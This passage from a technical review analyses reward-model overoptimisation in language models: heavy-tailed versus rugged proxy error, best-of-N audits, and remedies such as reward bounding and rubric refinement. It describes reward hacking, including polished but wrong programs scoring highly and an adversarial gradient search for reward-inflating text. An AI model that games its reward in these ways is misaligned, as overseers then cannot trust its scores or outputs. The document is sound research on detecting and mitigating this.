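Both methods describe only the scores in the sample, but the theorems on heavy tails concern scores beyond any sample. If none of 30,000 responses has a particular flaw, the flaw could still affect about one response in 10,000. In the earlier example where a policy gained 15 points for 0.02 nats, the responses in the extreme tail had a probability of one in $10^{12}$ under the base policy, so no feasible sample would have included any of them.

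Best-of-N results have the same limitation, because Gui and colleagues proved that, for any chosen N, a small enough share of heavy-tailed errors leaves results up to that N almost unchanged.

How much this matters depends on the optimiser. Best-of-64 depends mainly on the top few per cent of scores, which a modest sample covers, but gradient-based training can reach far higher scores.

### The tail of the score and the tail of the error

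The theorems concern the tail of the error X, but without labels a researcher can observe only the tail of the score U. If the true reward V is bounded, as it is when answers are either right or wrong, U and X differ by a limited amount, so their upper tails are both heavy or both light. If V is unbounded, one tail can be heavy and the other light. Kwa and colleagues note that U can have a light tail even when X and V both have heavy ones, though they consider this unusual.

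For example, suppose that a few responses contain dangerous advice, that the harm they do follows a power law, and that the reward model scores them like any other response. The scores are then light-tailed, but the errors, which include the overlooked harm, are heavy-tailed. Optimising the score wouldn't favour the dangerous responses, though, because they don't score especially highly.

A light-tailed score is no guarantee of safety either, because the size of the error may still depend on quality.

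### Random, ordinary and adversarial text

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts that Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary language model, had written after an opening of five random tokens.

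The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. For Llama's texts, the exponential Q-Q plot bent downwards and the Hill estimate did not stabilise. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, the exponential Q-Q plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range. That estimate is weak evidence for a power law, since normal scores can produce it too. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's texts, because Llama is a more realistic base policy than a generator of random tokens.

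Their samples pool texts with different openings, while best-of-N compares responses to a single prompt. Pooling probably makes the result more reassuring, because the tail of a pool is at least as heavy as the tail of any sizeable part of it.

Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also searched for them with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. After 1,000 rounds of changes, the best text scored 2.24 with Starling, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. But Llama would almost never write it, since its log-probability was −1,339.7. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of

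$$0.01\,(\log 0.01+1339.7)\approx 13.35\ \text{nats},$$

and its average score would rise by only 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026. Best-of-N has the same KL divergence when N is about 1.7 million, and would raise the score far more.

A heavy tail that defeats a KL penalty would look very different. To raise the average by ten points with a KL divergence of only 0.13 nats, a text this improbable would have to score about 100,000. Finding many such texts would barely change the calculation. Having a million equally improbable texts, used 1% of the time in total, would reduce the KL divergence by only 0.14 nats. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts and one reward model.

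### Scores of right and wrong answers

More recently, Yano and colleagues used 10,000 labelled answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They scored the answers with six reward models from near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark.

They tested how well various distributions fitted the scores that the six reward models gave to mathematics answers by one language model, Pythia-12B. For the four Skywork reward models, replacing the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which allows heavier tails, raised the share of problems with an acceptable fit to the wrong answers' scores by at most four percentage points. A skewed normal distribution raised it by 20 to 35 points. These scores therefore seem lopsided rather than heavy-tailed.

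Yano and colleagues' reported likelihoods suggest that each fit used only about 300 wrong answers, too few to tell us much about scores rarer than one in a few hundred. Neither these fits nor Kwa and colleagues' measurements show that real reward models have heavy-tailed error, but they can't rule it out among rarer scores.

Yano and colleagues also compared the scores of right and wrong answers in 18 cases, pairing each of the six reward models with each of three sets of answers. Right answers had the higher average in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. This pattern leads to overoptimisation when scores are normally distributed, so they suggest that reward hacking may be frequent in practice.

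That conclusion looks too strong. The crossover formula given earlier implies that the best wrong answer would catch up with the best right one before N = 10,000 in only nine of the 16 cases. In the other seven, the crossover N ranges from about 25,000 to numbers far too large to matter. In all nine cases with an early crossover, the wrong answers' scores have a longer lower tail than upper tail, so much of their extra variance comes from very low scores, which can't win in best-of-N.

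Accuracy does sometimes decline, most often with a reward model called RAMO. Yano and colleagues propose a rule for stopping sampling early that needs no labels. After at least 32 samples, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treats the one with the higher average as the right answers, and stops if the estimated crossover has passed. In one set of results, on problems where accuracy declined, it fell from 19.0% to 5.7% at the largest budget without the rule, and to 11.6% with the rule, which used about a third fewer samples. These problems were chosen because they showed a decline, so the figures indicate how bad a decline can be, not how common declines are. Across all problems in the same set, accuracy with the rule rose from 31.5% to 35.0%.

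### Selecting by the tail of the score

Another method without labels uses the tail of the scores to decide how strongly to favour high ones. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose to make this choice separately for each prompt. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and model the gap below the maximum as

$$P(1-U\le g)=g^{1/\kappa}.$$

They call the tail heavy when κ is large. At κ = 10, 79% of responses score within 0.1 of the maximum, and at κ = 0.1, only one in ten billion does. This differs from the heavy tails in the theorems, where scores have no upper limit.

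They estimate κ by applying the Hill estimator to the gaps:

$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-U_{(K+1)}}{1-U_{(i)}},$$

where K is about the square root of the number of responses. The estimate then sets

$$\alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0},$$

and the method picks each response with a probability proportional to $[1+(\alpha-1)U/\lambda]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. When α is close to 1, these are the exponential weights of soft best-of-N. When α is close to 2, the weights increase only linearly with the score, much as in InferenceTimePessimism, the cautious method described earlier.

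The reasoning comes from an upper bound on the loss of true reward. For large κ, the bound for soft best-of-N includes a term $\varepsilon/(4\lambda^2\kappa)$, where ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error. This term grows without limit as λ shrinks, that is, as selection becomes more aggressive. With linear weights, the corresponding term is $\varepsilon/(4(\lambda+1)^2\kappa)$, which stays finite. For small κ, high scores are rare and exponential weights are better at picking them out. But the actual losses may not be in the same order as their upper bounds.

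Hsu and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 responses per prompt. Ordinary and soft best-of-N typically improved and then declined, while the cautious method levelled off early. Their adaptive method avoided the decline and reached a higher true reward than the cautious one. They found a similar pattern on AlpacaFarm, where another reward model supplied the true reward. They also estimated κ for 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses each. The estimates varied widely, and they take this as a reason not to use the same weights for every prompt.

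The method adapts to the shape of the scores rather than to their accuracy. In the main experiments, $\kappa_0$ is the median estimate across prompts, so half of the prompts get an α above 1.5 however good the reward model is. The estimate also depends on the scale, because squaring every gap doubles $\hat\kappa$ without changing the ranking. With 64 responses, the estimate has a typical error of about 35%, and Hsu and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable with fewer than 50. Their results suggest that a compromise between bold and cautious selection works well, but they don't show that the tail of the scores reveals where the reward model is wrong.

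### An audit of 65 pairings

Gui and colleagues used a public collection of labelled responses to test whether the responses that real reward models score highest are good. The collection covers five tasks (mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions), and a program can check every answer. Each task has about 500 prompts, and each prompt has 32 responses written by four language models from 2024. They paired each task with each of 13 reward models, which gave 65 pairings.

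For each pairing, they calculated the tail excess, here the average accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt minus the average accuracy of all 32. It was negative in only six pairings, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems:

| Reward model | Right program outscores wrong one | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
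| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise and fall in accuracy. In the last four rows, accuracy was highest with no selection, and the reward model scored the wrong program higher more than half the time. These reward models score programs badly in general, not just at the top. Up to N = 32, the audit therefore found one clear case of overoptimisation in 65 pairings. Nemotron did poorly despite having 340 billion parameters.

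The label-free stopping rule would probably fail on those four pairings, because it assumes that right answers score higher on average.

The highest-scoring wrong programs looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer, more often ran without syntax errors, and were 13 percentage points more likely to come with explanatory prose, but they were less likely to include examples or checks of the code. Gui and colleagues warn that these associations don't establish what caused the high scores.

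The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points on programs by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku.

### Does the top predict better than overall accuracy?

Gui and colleagues then tested whether the tail excess could predict when a developer should limit N. They split each pairing's prompts in half, chose the best N up to 32 on one half, and measured on the other whether this cap beat N = 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process, for 130 tests in total. The cap clearly helped in nine, eight of them on MBPP+.

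They scored each predictor by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random case where the cap helps than to a random case where it doesn't. Guessing would therefore score 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Overall ranking accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

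The spread of the highest scores predicted no better than guessing, as one would expect if the shape of the scores is a poor guide to which responses are good. Tail excess and overall ranking accuracy predicted almost equally well. The interval for the difference between them (−0.003 to 0.042) includes zero, so this comparison doesn't establish that either is better. There were also only nine successes, and some came from two halves of the same pairing.

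Overall accuracy probably did well because most of the failing reward models were inaccurate everywhere. With only 32 responses per prompt, the audit had little chance of finding defects confined to the top 1% of scores, which overall accuracy misses.

Developers can also use tail calibration to decide how large N can safely be. On the six pairings with a negative tail excess, capping N this way raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over N = 32. Soft best-of-N also gained 9.2 points after Gui and colleagues tuned its strength on the same labelled half. A developer with labelled data can therefore do just as well by selecting less aggressively as by capping N.

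### A failure that depended on formatting

Gui and colleagues found a more familiar rise and fall in a separate experiment. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models scored every answer both with and without the question. The only statistically clear decline occurred on the competition problems, when a reward model called Tulu scored the answers without the question.

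The obvious explanation is that Tulu couldn't judge an answer without knowing the question. To test this, they replaced the question with the words "Question omitted" or with the question from another problem:

| What Tulu scored | Right answer outscores wrong one | Excess in top 1% (points) | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 256 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
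| Answer alone | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| "Question omitted" and answer | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the 6-point loss is statistically clear. The failure disappeared when the question was omitted but the usual format was kept, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation. When Tulu received the answer alone, the format also changed from a conversation to a single message, which made the answer look as if the user had written it. That change probably contributed to the failure. A simple preference for length doesn't explain it either, because the top-scoring answers in this condition were shorter than the others. They were also less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

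The experiment also shows the limits of overall ranking accuracy. With the answer alone, Tulu ranked 57% of pairs correctly on the school problems, slightly fewer than on the competition problems, but accuracy on the school problems fell by no more than chance could explain.

### Errors at the top during training

The highest scores matter in training with a KL penalty as well as in best-of-N. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse a simple case where the true reward V is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base policy. They assume that the proxy only rearranges these values, so all responses with the same true reward get the same score, and the scores are uniform too. If Q(u) is the true reward of responses with score u, the exact optimum has an average true reward of

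$$\frac{\int_0^1 Q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

This resembles the best-of-N identity, with $e^{u/\beta}$ in place of $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence depends only on β. At β = 0.1 it is 1.3 nats, and the top tenth of scores has 63% of the weight while the bottom half has 0.7%.

Zhang and colleagues used the formula to compare proxies that reverse the order of either the best or the worst responses. The table applies it to three such proxies:

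| KL divergence (nats) | Correct proxy | Top 10% reversed | Top 50% reversed | Bottom 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

A proxy that ranks only the best tenth of responses correctly does badly at first, but under strong optimisation it does almost as well as a fully correct proxy. If the proxy instead reverses the ranking of the top half, the true reward rises and then falls as optimisation increases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region.

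More precisely, it comes from errors among responses with high *proxy* rewards. Reversing the top 10% does limited damage, because the highest-scoring responses still come from the best tenth, with a true reward of at least 0.9. The worst error is giving a very bad response a very high score, so a developer who checked only whether the proxy could tell excellent responses from good ones would miss it.

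To improve accuracy at the top, Zhang and colleagues worked with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria for judging responses to a given prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the initial rubrics, and a smaller model checked which criteria each response met. GPT-4.1 then refined the rubrics by looking for differences between pairs of responses, either merely good ones from a weaker model or great ones from a stronger model. With each set of rubrics, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often its responses beat those of a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as judge:

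| Rubrics | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Comparing one good pair with one great pair is the fairest test of their idea, because both involve the same amount of refinement. The great pair did better by 3.1 to 4.1 points in these columns, but by only 0.3 points on a second set of general prompts. The larger gains from using four pairs can't all be due to better responses, because four pairs also give GPT-4.1 more chances to improve the rubric. Zhang and colleagues report that refinement with better and more diverse responses also reduced overoptimisation in longer training runs.

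GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so some of the improvement could reflect its own preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to make the judge's preferences the true reward, as in the gold-model experiment. On a separate health benchmark with criteria from experts, the models' score rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

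## What evidence would separate the two explanations?

The best evidence would come from cases where the two explanations predict different results. For example, training on a perfectly smooth proxy can go far past the best output, while a proxy with many peaks can do almost no harm.

### A smooth proxy that leads too far

Suppose each output is a number x, the proxy reward is U = x and the true reward is V = x − x²/10. The true reward peaks at x = 5, returns to zero at x = 10 and is negative beyond that. The proxy has a constant slope and no peaks, so steady ascent on the proxy passes the best output without slowing down.

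Suppose the base policy draws x from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and training changes only the mean.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Best of 1,000 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Best of 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Training, mean at 5 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Training, mean at 10 | 10.0 | −0.1 |

Best-of-N overoptimises only slightly, because it can't reach outputs that the base policy almost never produces. Training can.

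Flattening this proxy would not help. The lowest score within a radius r of x is x − r, which has the same slope as the proxy itself. A penalty on the gradient norm would subtract the same amount at every step, and a team monitoring steepness would see no change.

Measuring the true reward of the top-scoring outputs works better, but only if the team repeats it. Under the base policy, true reward rises with the score for all but the top 0.13% of outputs, so the team could easily miss the problem in an audit of 1,000 outputs. Once the mean score reaches 4, the top 16% of outputs are past the score where true reward peaks. A fresh audit would then show the team the problem while average true reward was still rising.

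A reward model's preference for length may be a real case of this kind. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from response length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly for short responses, levelled off for longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. This curve averages over many responses of each length, so individual scores may still be jagged around it. Part of the rise may reflect better answers, since very short ones often leave something out.

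Response length can account for much of the improvement from training. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human feedback produced. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer responses met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but no more of those that required something to be absent. They also made more factual claims, each of which could be wrong. These are correlations, and the study does not claim that length caused the errors.

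### A rugged proxy that does little harm

Now suppose that the error is never larger than e in either direction. Let ŷ be the output with the highest proxy reward and y\* the one with the highest true reward. Then

$$V(\hat y)\;\ge\;U(\hat y)-e\;\ge\;U(y^*)-e\;\ge\;V(y^*)-2e.$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because no output has a higher proxy reward than ŷ. A full search therefore loses at most 2e of true reward, however many local optima the proxy has. For the earlier proxy with a ripple of height 0.05, the maximum loss is 0.1, and the actual loss was 0.018.

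The same argument works for averages over a policy. If training does not lower the average proxy reward, it can't lower the average true reward by more than 2e. This holds for every optimiser, so overoptimisation can be severe only where the error is large. However, e has to bound the error on every output the optimiser might reach. A small average error isn't enough, because best-of-N can pick out a bad response that appears only once in 10,000 samples.

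An optimiser on a rugged proxy can get stuck on a low peak. This is under-optimisation, because the proxy reward has stopped rising as well as the true reward. The remedy is more searching, such as fresh starts or larger steps, whereas the remedy for overoptimisation is less. A team can tell the two problems apart only by tracking both rewards. If the proxy reward is still rising while the true reward falls, the optimiser isn't stuck.

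Even large errors may do little harm if they are random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed. They then corrupted the rewards at random, in the main version by sometimes inverting every test result for all the responses to a prompt. When they did this up to 20% of the time, the final score was within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with correct rewards, and at 30% it was two points lower. These results are uncertain, and at 20% the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

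Training still works because inverting all the results exactly reverses the update. If this happens with probability p, the average update before clipping is 1 − 2p times the correct one. At p = 20%, it still points in the right direction, at 60% of the correct size.

Flipping results separately for each response is closer to ruggedness, because similar responses then get different scores. At a rate of 10%, this lowered the final score by two to three points, while inverting whole groups barely lowered it, though each setting had only two runs. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the policy had no lasting peak to find, as it would in a fixed rugged landscape.

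Another experiment replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether a program would pass. The best score was 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 90.0% with real tests. The weaker judge's errors may have done more harm because they were systematic, or because there were more of them.

### How a limited slope limits the tail

Ruggedness and tails are not entirely separate. Suppose that a vector Z of independent standard normal numbers determines the output, as in image generators that start from random noise. Suppose also that the error changes by at most L for each unit of distance in Z. The error is then at most X(0) + L‖Z‖. Very long normal vectors are about as rare as very large normal numbers, so the error must have a light upper tail. A standard theorem, known as Gaussian concentration, gives a sharper limit that holds in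 any number of dimensions:

$$P\big(X>\mathbb{E}[X]+t\big)\le e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}.$$

In this setting, a heavy-tailed error must therefore have a slope that grows without limit, but it doesn't have to be rugged. For example, if Z is a normal random variable, the error $e^{Z}$ is heavy-tailed but rises smoothly and has no local peaks. A slope that grows without limit also doesn't guarantee a heavy tail. The slope of $|Z|^k$ grows without limit for any k above 1, but the tail is heavy only for k above 2.

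The same condition limits how much training can lower the true reward. A policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the base policy can raise the average error by at most $L\sqrt{2K}$. If its average proxy reward is no lower than the base policy's, its average true reward can be at most $L\sqrt{2K}$ below the base policy's. With L = 0.1 and K = 10, that limit is about 0.45.

A gentle slope therefore rules out heavy tails and slows the decline, but it doesn't prevent one, because an error that changes gradually can still keep favouring worse outputs. The result is also hard to apply to real systems. In an image generator, a small change in the noise may change the image a lot, which can make L very large. In a language model, a tiny change in the random numbers can switch one word for another, so there may be no finite L.

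### When does an optimiser find a spike?

A very steep error can have almost no effect on the tail. Suppose outputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the proxy is accurate except for one spike at a random place. The spike is a cone with radius 0.1 and height h, so its slope is 10h. A random output lands on it with probability $0.1^n$.

Gradient ascent finds the spike only if its path crosses it. The table compares sampling with a straight path of length 1 through the middle of the ball.

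| Dimensions | Chance that one sample lands on the spike | Samples for an even chance | Chance that the path crosses the spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 69 | 1 in 14 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 7 billion | 1 in 700 million |

In ten dimensions, gradient ascent is about as likely to hit the spike as 14 samples are, so best-of-1,000 is more likely to hit it than gradient ascent is. Halving the spike's radius while keeping its height fixed makes it twice as steep, but a sample is then 1,024 times less likely to land on it. For a given height, a steeper spike is therefore less dangerous to either optimiser.

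The result changes if the proxy rises gently towards the spike from every direction. Gradient ascent then reaches the spike from any starting point, while the chance of sampling it stays the same. The gentle slope around the spike causes the overoptimisation, so a team monitoring steepness would notice nothing until the policy had almost reached the spike.

Many small ripples give gradients a different advantage. Take an image with n = 786,432 numbers and an error of

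$$X=\frac hn\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(ky_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the i-th number. If the images are spread over many waves, the ripples mostly cancel, and the error has a standard deviation of only h/1,254. Even the largest error in a million random images would be about 0.4% of h. Gradient ascent can reach the full h from almost any image by moving each number at most half a wave. No feasible sample from the base policy would reveal this, so it is the clearest case for the ruggedness explanation.

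But if the waves are short, the image looks the same after the climb, so the proxy reward rises sharply while the true reward hardly changes. For the true reward to fall far, either tiny changes must matter to quality, as when one digit makes an answer wrong, or the error must keep leading in the same direction over a long distance, in which case a smooth trend causes the harm.

### What existing remedies can tell us

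Flattening the reward raised the true reward in several experiments with gradient-based training, which favours the ruggedness explanation. But flattening may also improve how the reward ranks outputs. Researchers could check this by ranking the same fixed sample of outputs with the original and flattened rewards. If the flattened reward's top-ranked outputs are better, part of its benefit doesn't depend on the path of training. The gradient penalty that Ackermann and colleagues use is a cleaner test because it leaves the reward unchanged, although it can also change how fast the policy learns.

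Bounding the reward leaves the ranking alone. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare each response with one or more reference responses from the starting model. They replace the proxy reward U with the average of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U-U_{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $U_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Like the squashing described earlier, this leaves best-of-N and tail calibration unchanged for any given prompt.

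They trained a 2-billion-parameter model by PPO with this reward and several alternatives. The table shows how often another language model judged the trained model's responses better than the starting model's, after a correction for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original proxy | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
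| Bounded by the formula above | 70.8% |

With the original proxy, the model eventually wrote incoherent or long-winded text. A fixed ceiling helped, but clipping failed, probably because its limits rose with the scores, so the policy could always increase its reward.

Since the ranking stayed the same, tail calibration under the base policy can't explain the difference between 0.1% and 70.8%. The size of the scores matters in PPO. But either explanation could account for the improvement, because bounding both removes extreme scores and flattens the reward where scores are high. At five points above the reference, the slope is 38 times smaller than at the reference. Bounding also makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, and Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty tenfold improved the win rate too.

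Another part of the benefit comes from keeping PPO's critic stable, which has little to do with either explanation. The critic is a second network that predicts future reward, and very large rewards make it unstable. In further experiments with larger models, the proxy reward eventually collapsed along with the win rate, which is a breakdown of training rather than overoptimisation. With GRPO, which needs no critic, bounding made less difference. It raised the final win rate from about 52% to 62% for one 8-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 84% to 81% for a 4-billion-parameter one.

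One of their measurements does support the tail explanation. The bounded score can be read as the reward model's estimate of how likely the response is to beat the reference. It matched the judged win rate fairly well up to about 0.8, but higher scores predicted quality poorly.

Correcting the proxy only at the top is the most direct test of the tail explanation. In theory, Zhang and colleagues could change the order of the best responses while keeping both the distribution of scores and the KL divergence fixed. In practice, their refined rubrics changed more than that:

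| Rubrics | Accuracy on strong responses | Accuracy on weaker responses |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Using one great pair came closest to changing only how the strongest responses are scored, and it led to better training than using one good pair. But the rubrics that worked best in training, in the last row, were not the most accurate on strong responses, although the gap of 1.3 points could easily be chance with 1,000 prompts. Refinement can also make the reward smoother. If it adds criteria to a rubric, each one counts for less, so a small change to a response moves the score less.

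Any remedy can have side effects like these. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a length penalty. Its responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. They prove that a test on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish a remedy that works from one that shifts the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true rewards. They recommend testing each remedy on the outputs that best-of-N or further training produces.

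### The missing experiment

None of the studies discussed so far changes ruggedness and tail calibration separately. Ackermann and colleagues tracked sharpness and the reward model's accuracy during training, but not the true reward of the top-scoring responses. Gui and colleagues measured the top scores of 13 reward models, but only for best-of-N and without any local measure. Chen and colleagues studied many surrogates and search methods for software tuning, but combined local and global features into a single criterion.

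A decisive experiment could take the true reward V from a gold model and build two proxies by adding different errors to it. In the rugged proxy, a fixed scrambling function of the text would determine the error, so changing one word would give a completely different error. In the smooth proxy, the error would rise with the response's length. To match the error distributions, researchers would sort the base policy's responses into narrow bands of true reward. Within each band, both proxies would use the same set of error values, assigned by the scrambling function in the rugged proxy and by length in the smooth one.

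Matching only the tail of the error would not be enough because, as Majka and El-Mhamdi showed, the outcome also depends on which responses get the largest errors. Matching within bands controls for this by giving U and V nearly the same joint distribution for both proxies. Best-of-N should therefore give the same curve for both, so comparing the curves checks whether the construction worked.

The researchers would then train a policy on each proxy and compare the policies' true rewards after equal gains in proxy reward.

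| Result of training | What it would support |
|---|---|
| True reward falls sooner with the rugged proxy | Ruggedness causes harm that the tail doesn't capture |
| True reward falls equally with both | The joint distribution of U and V is enough to predict the decline |
| True reward falls sooner with the smooth proxy | Smooth errors are more dangerous because training can follow them |

The last result seems the most likely for language models, because a network can easily learn to write longer responses but can't learn a general rule for getting high scores from a scrambling function. The rugged proxy might do more damage for image generators, which can follow the slope of the reward directly. The experiment should therefore include both kinds of model, and the rugged error for images should have a usable slope, as the ripples above do.

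Training will eventually produce responses longer than any in the original sample, and the matching doesn't determine their error. The researchers could run one version where the error stops rising beyond the longest sampled length and another where it keeps rising. If only the second version led to a large fall in true reward, measurements on the base policy would have missed the error that mattered most.

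The researchers could change the tail without changing ruggedness by keeping one proxy and judging the same trained policies by two true rewards that differ only for the base policy's top-scoring 1% of responses. The proxy and the training would be the same in both cases, so the proxy's ruggedness could not explain any difference in the decline. This part could use saved copies of policies from earlier training runs, so it would need little extra compute.

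Artificial errors may not resemble those of real reward models, so the team should also compare a few dozen trained reward models. Before any optimisation, it would settle on two measures and put all the scores on a common scale. One measure could be the average squared change in score when a response is lightly reworded, alongside the change in its true reward. The other could be the average true reward of the top-scoring 1% of responses, minus the overall average. The team would repeat both measurements at intervals during training, since the policy's outputs change. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* raises the concern that feedback between an algorithm and its environment might create heavy tails that earlier tests didn't show.

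The number of reward models matters because the two measures may predict the decline almost equally well. If the true correlation between a measure and the decline is 0.5, an estimate from six reward models has a standard error of about 0.34. With 40 models, the standard error is about 0.12. That estimate is precise enough to show that a measure has some predictive value, but it may not be precise enough to show which measure is better.
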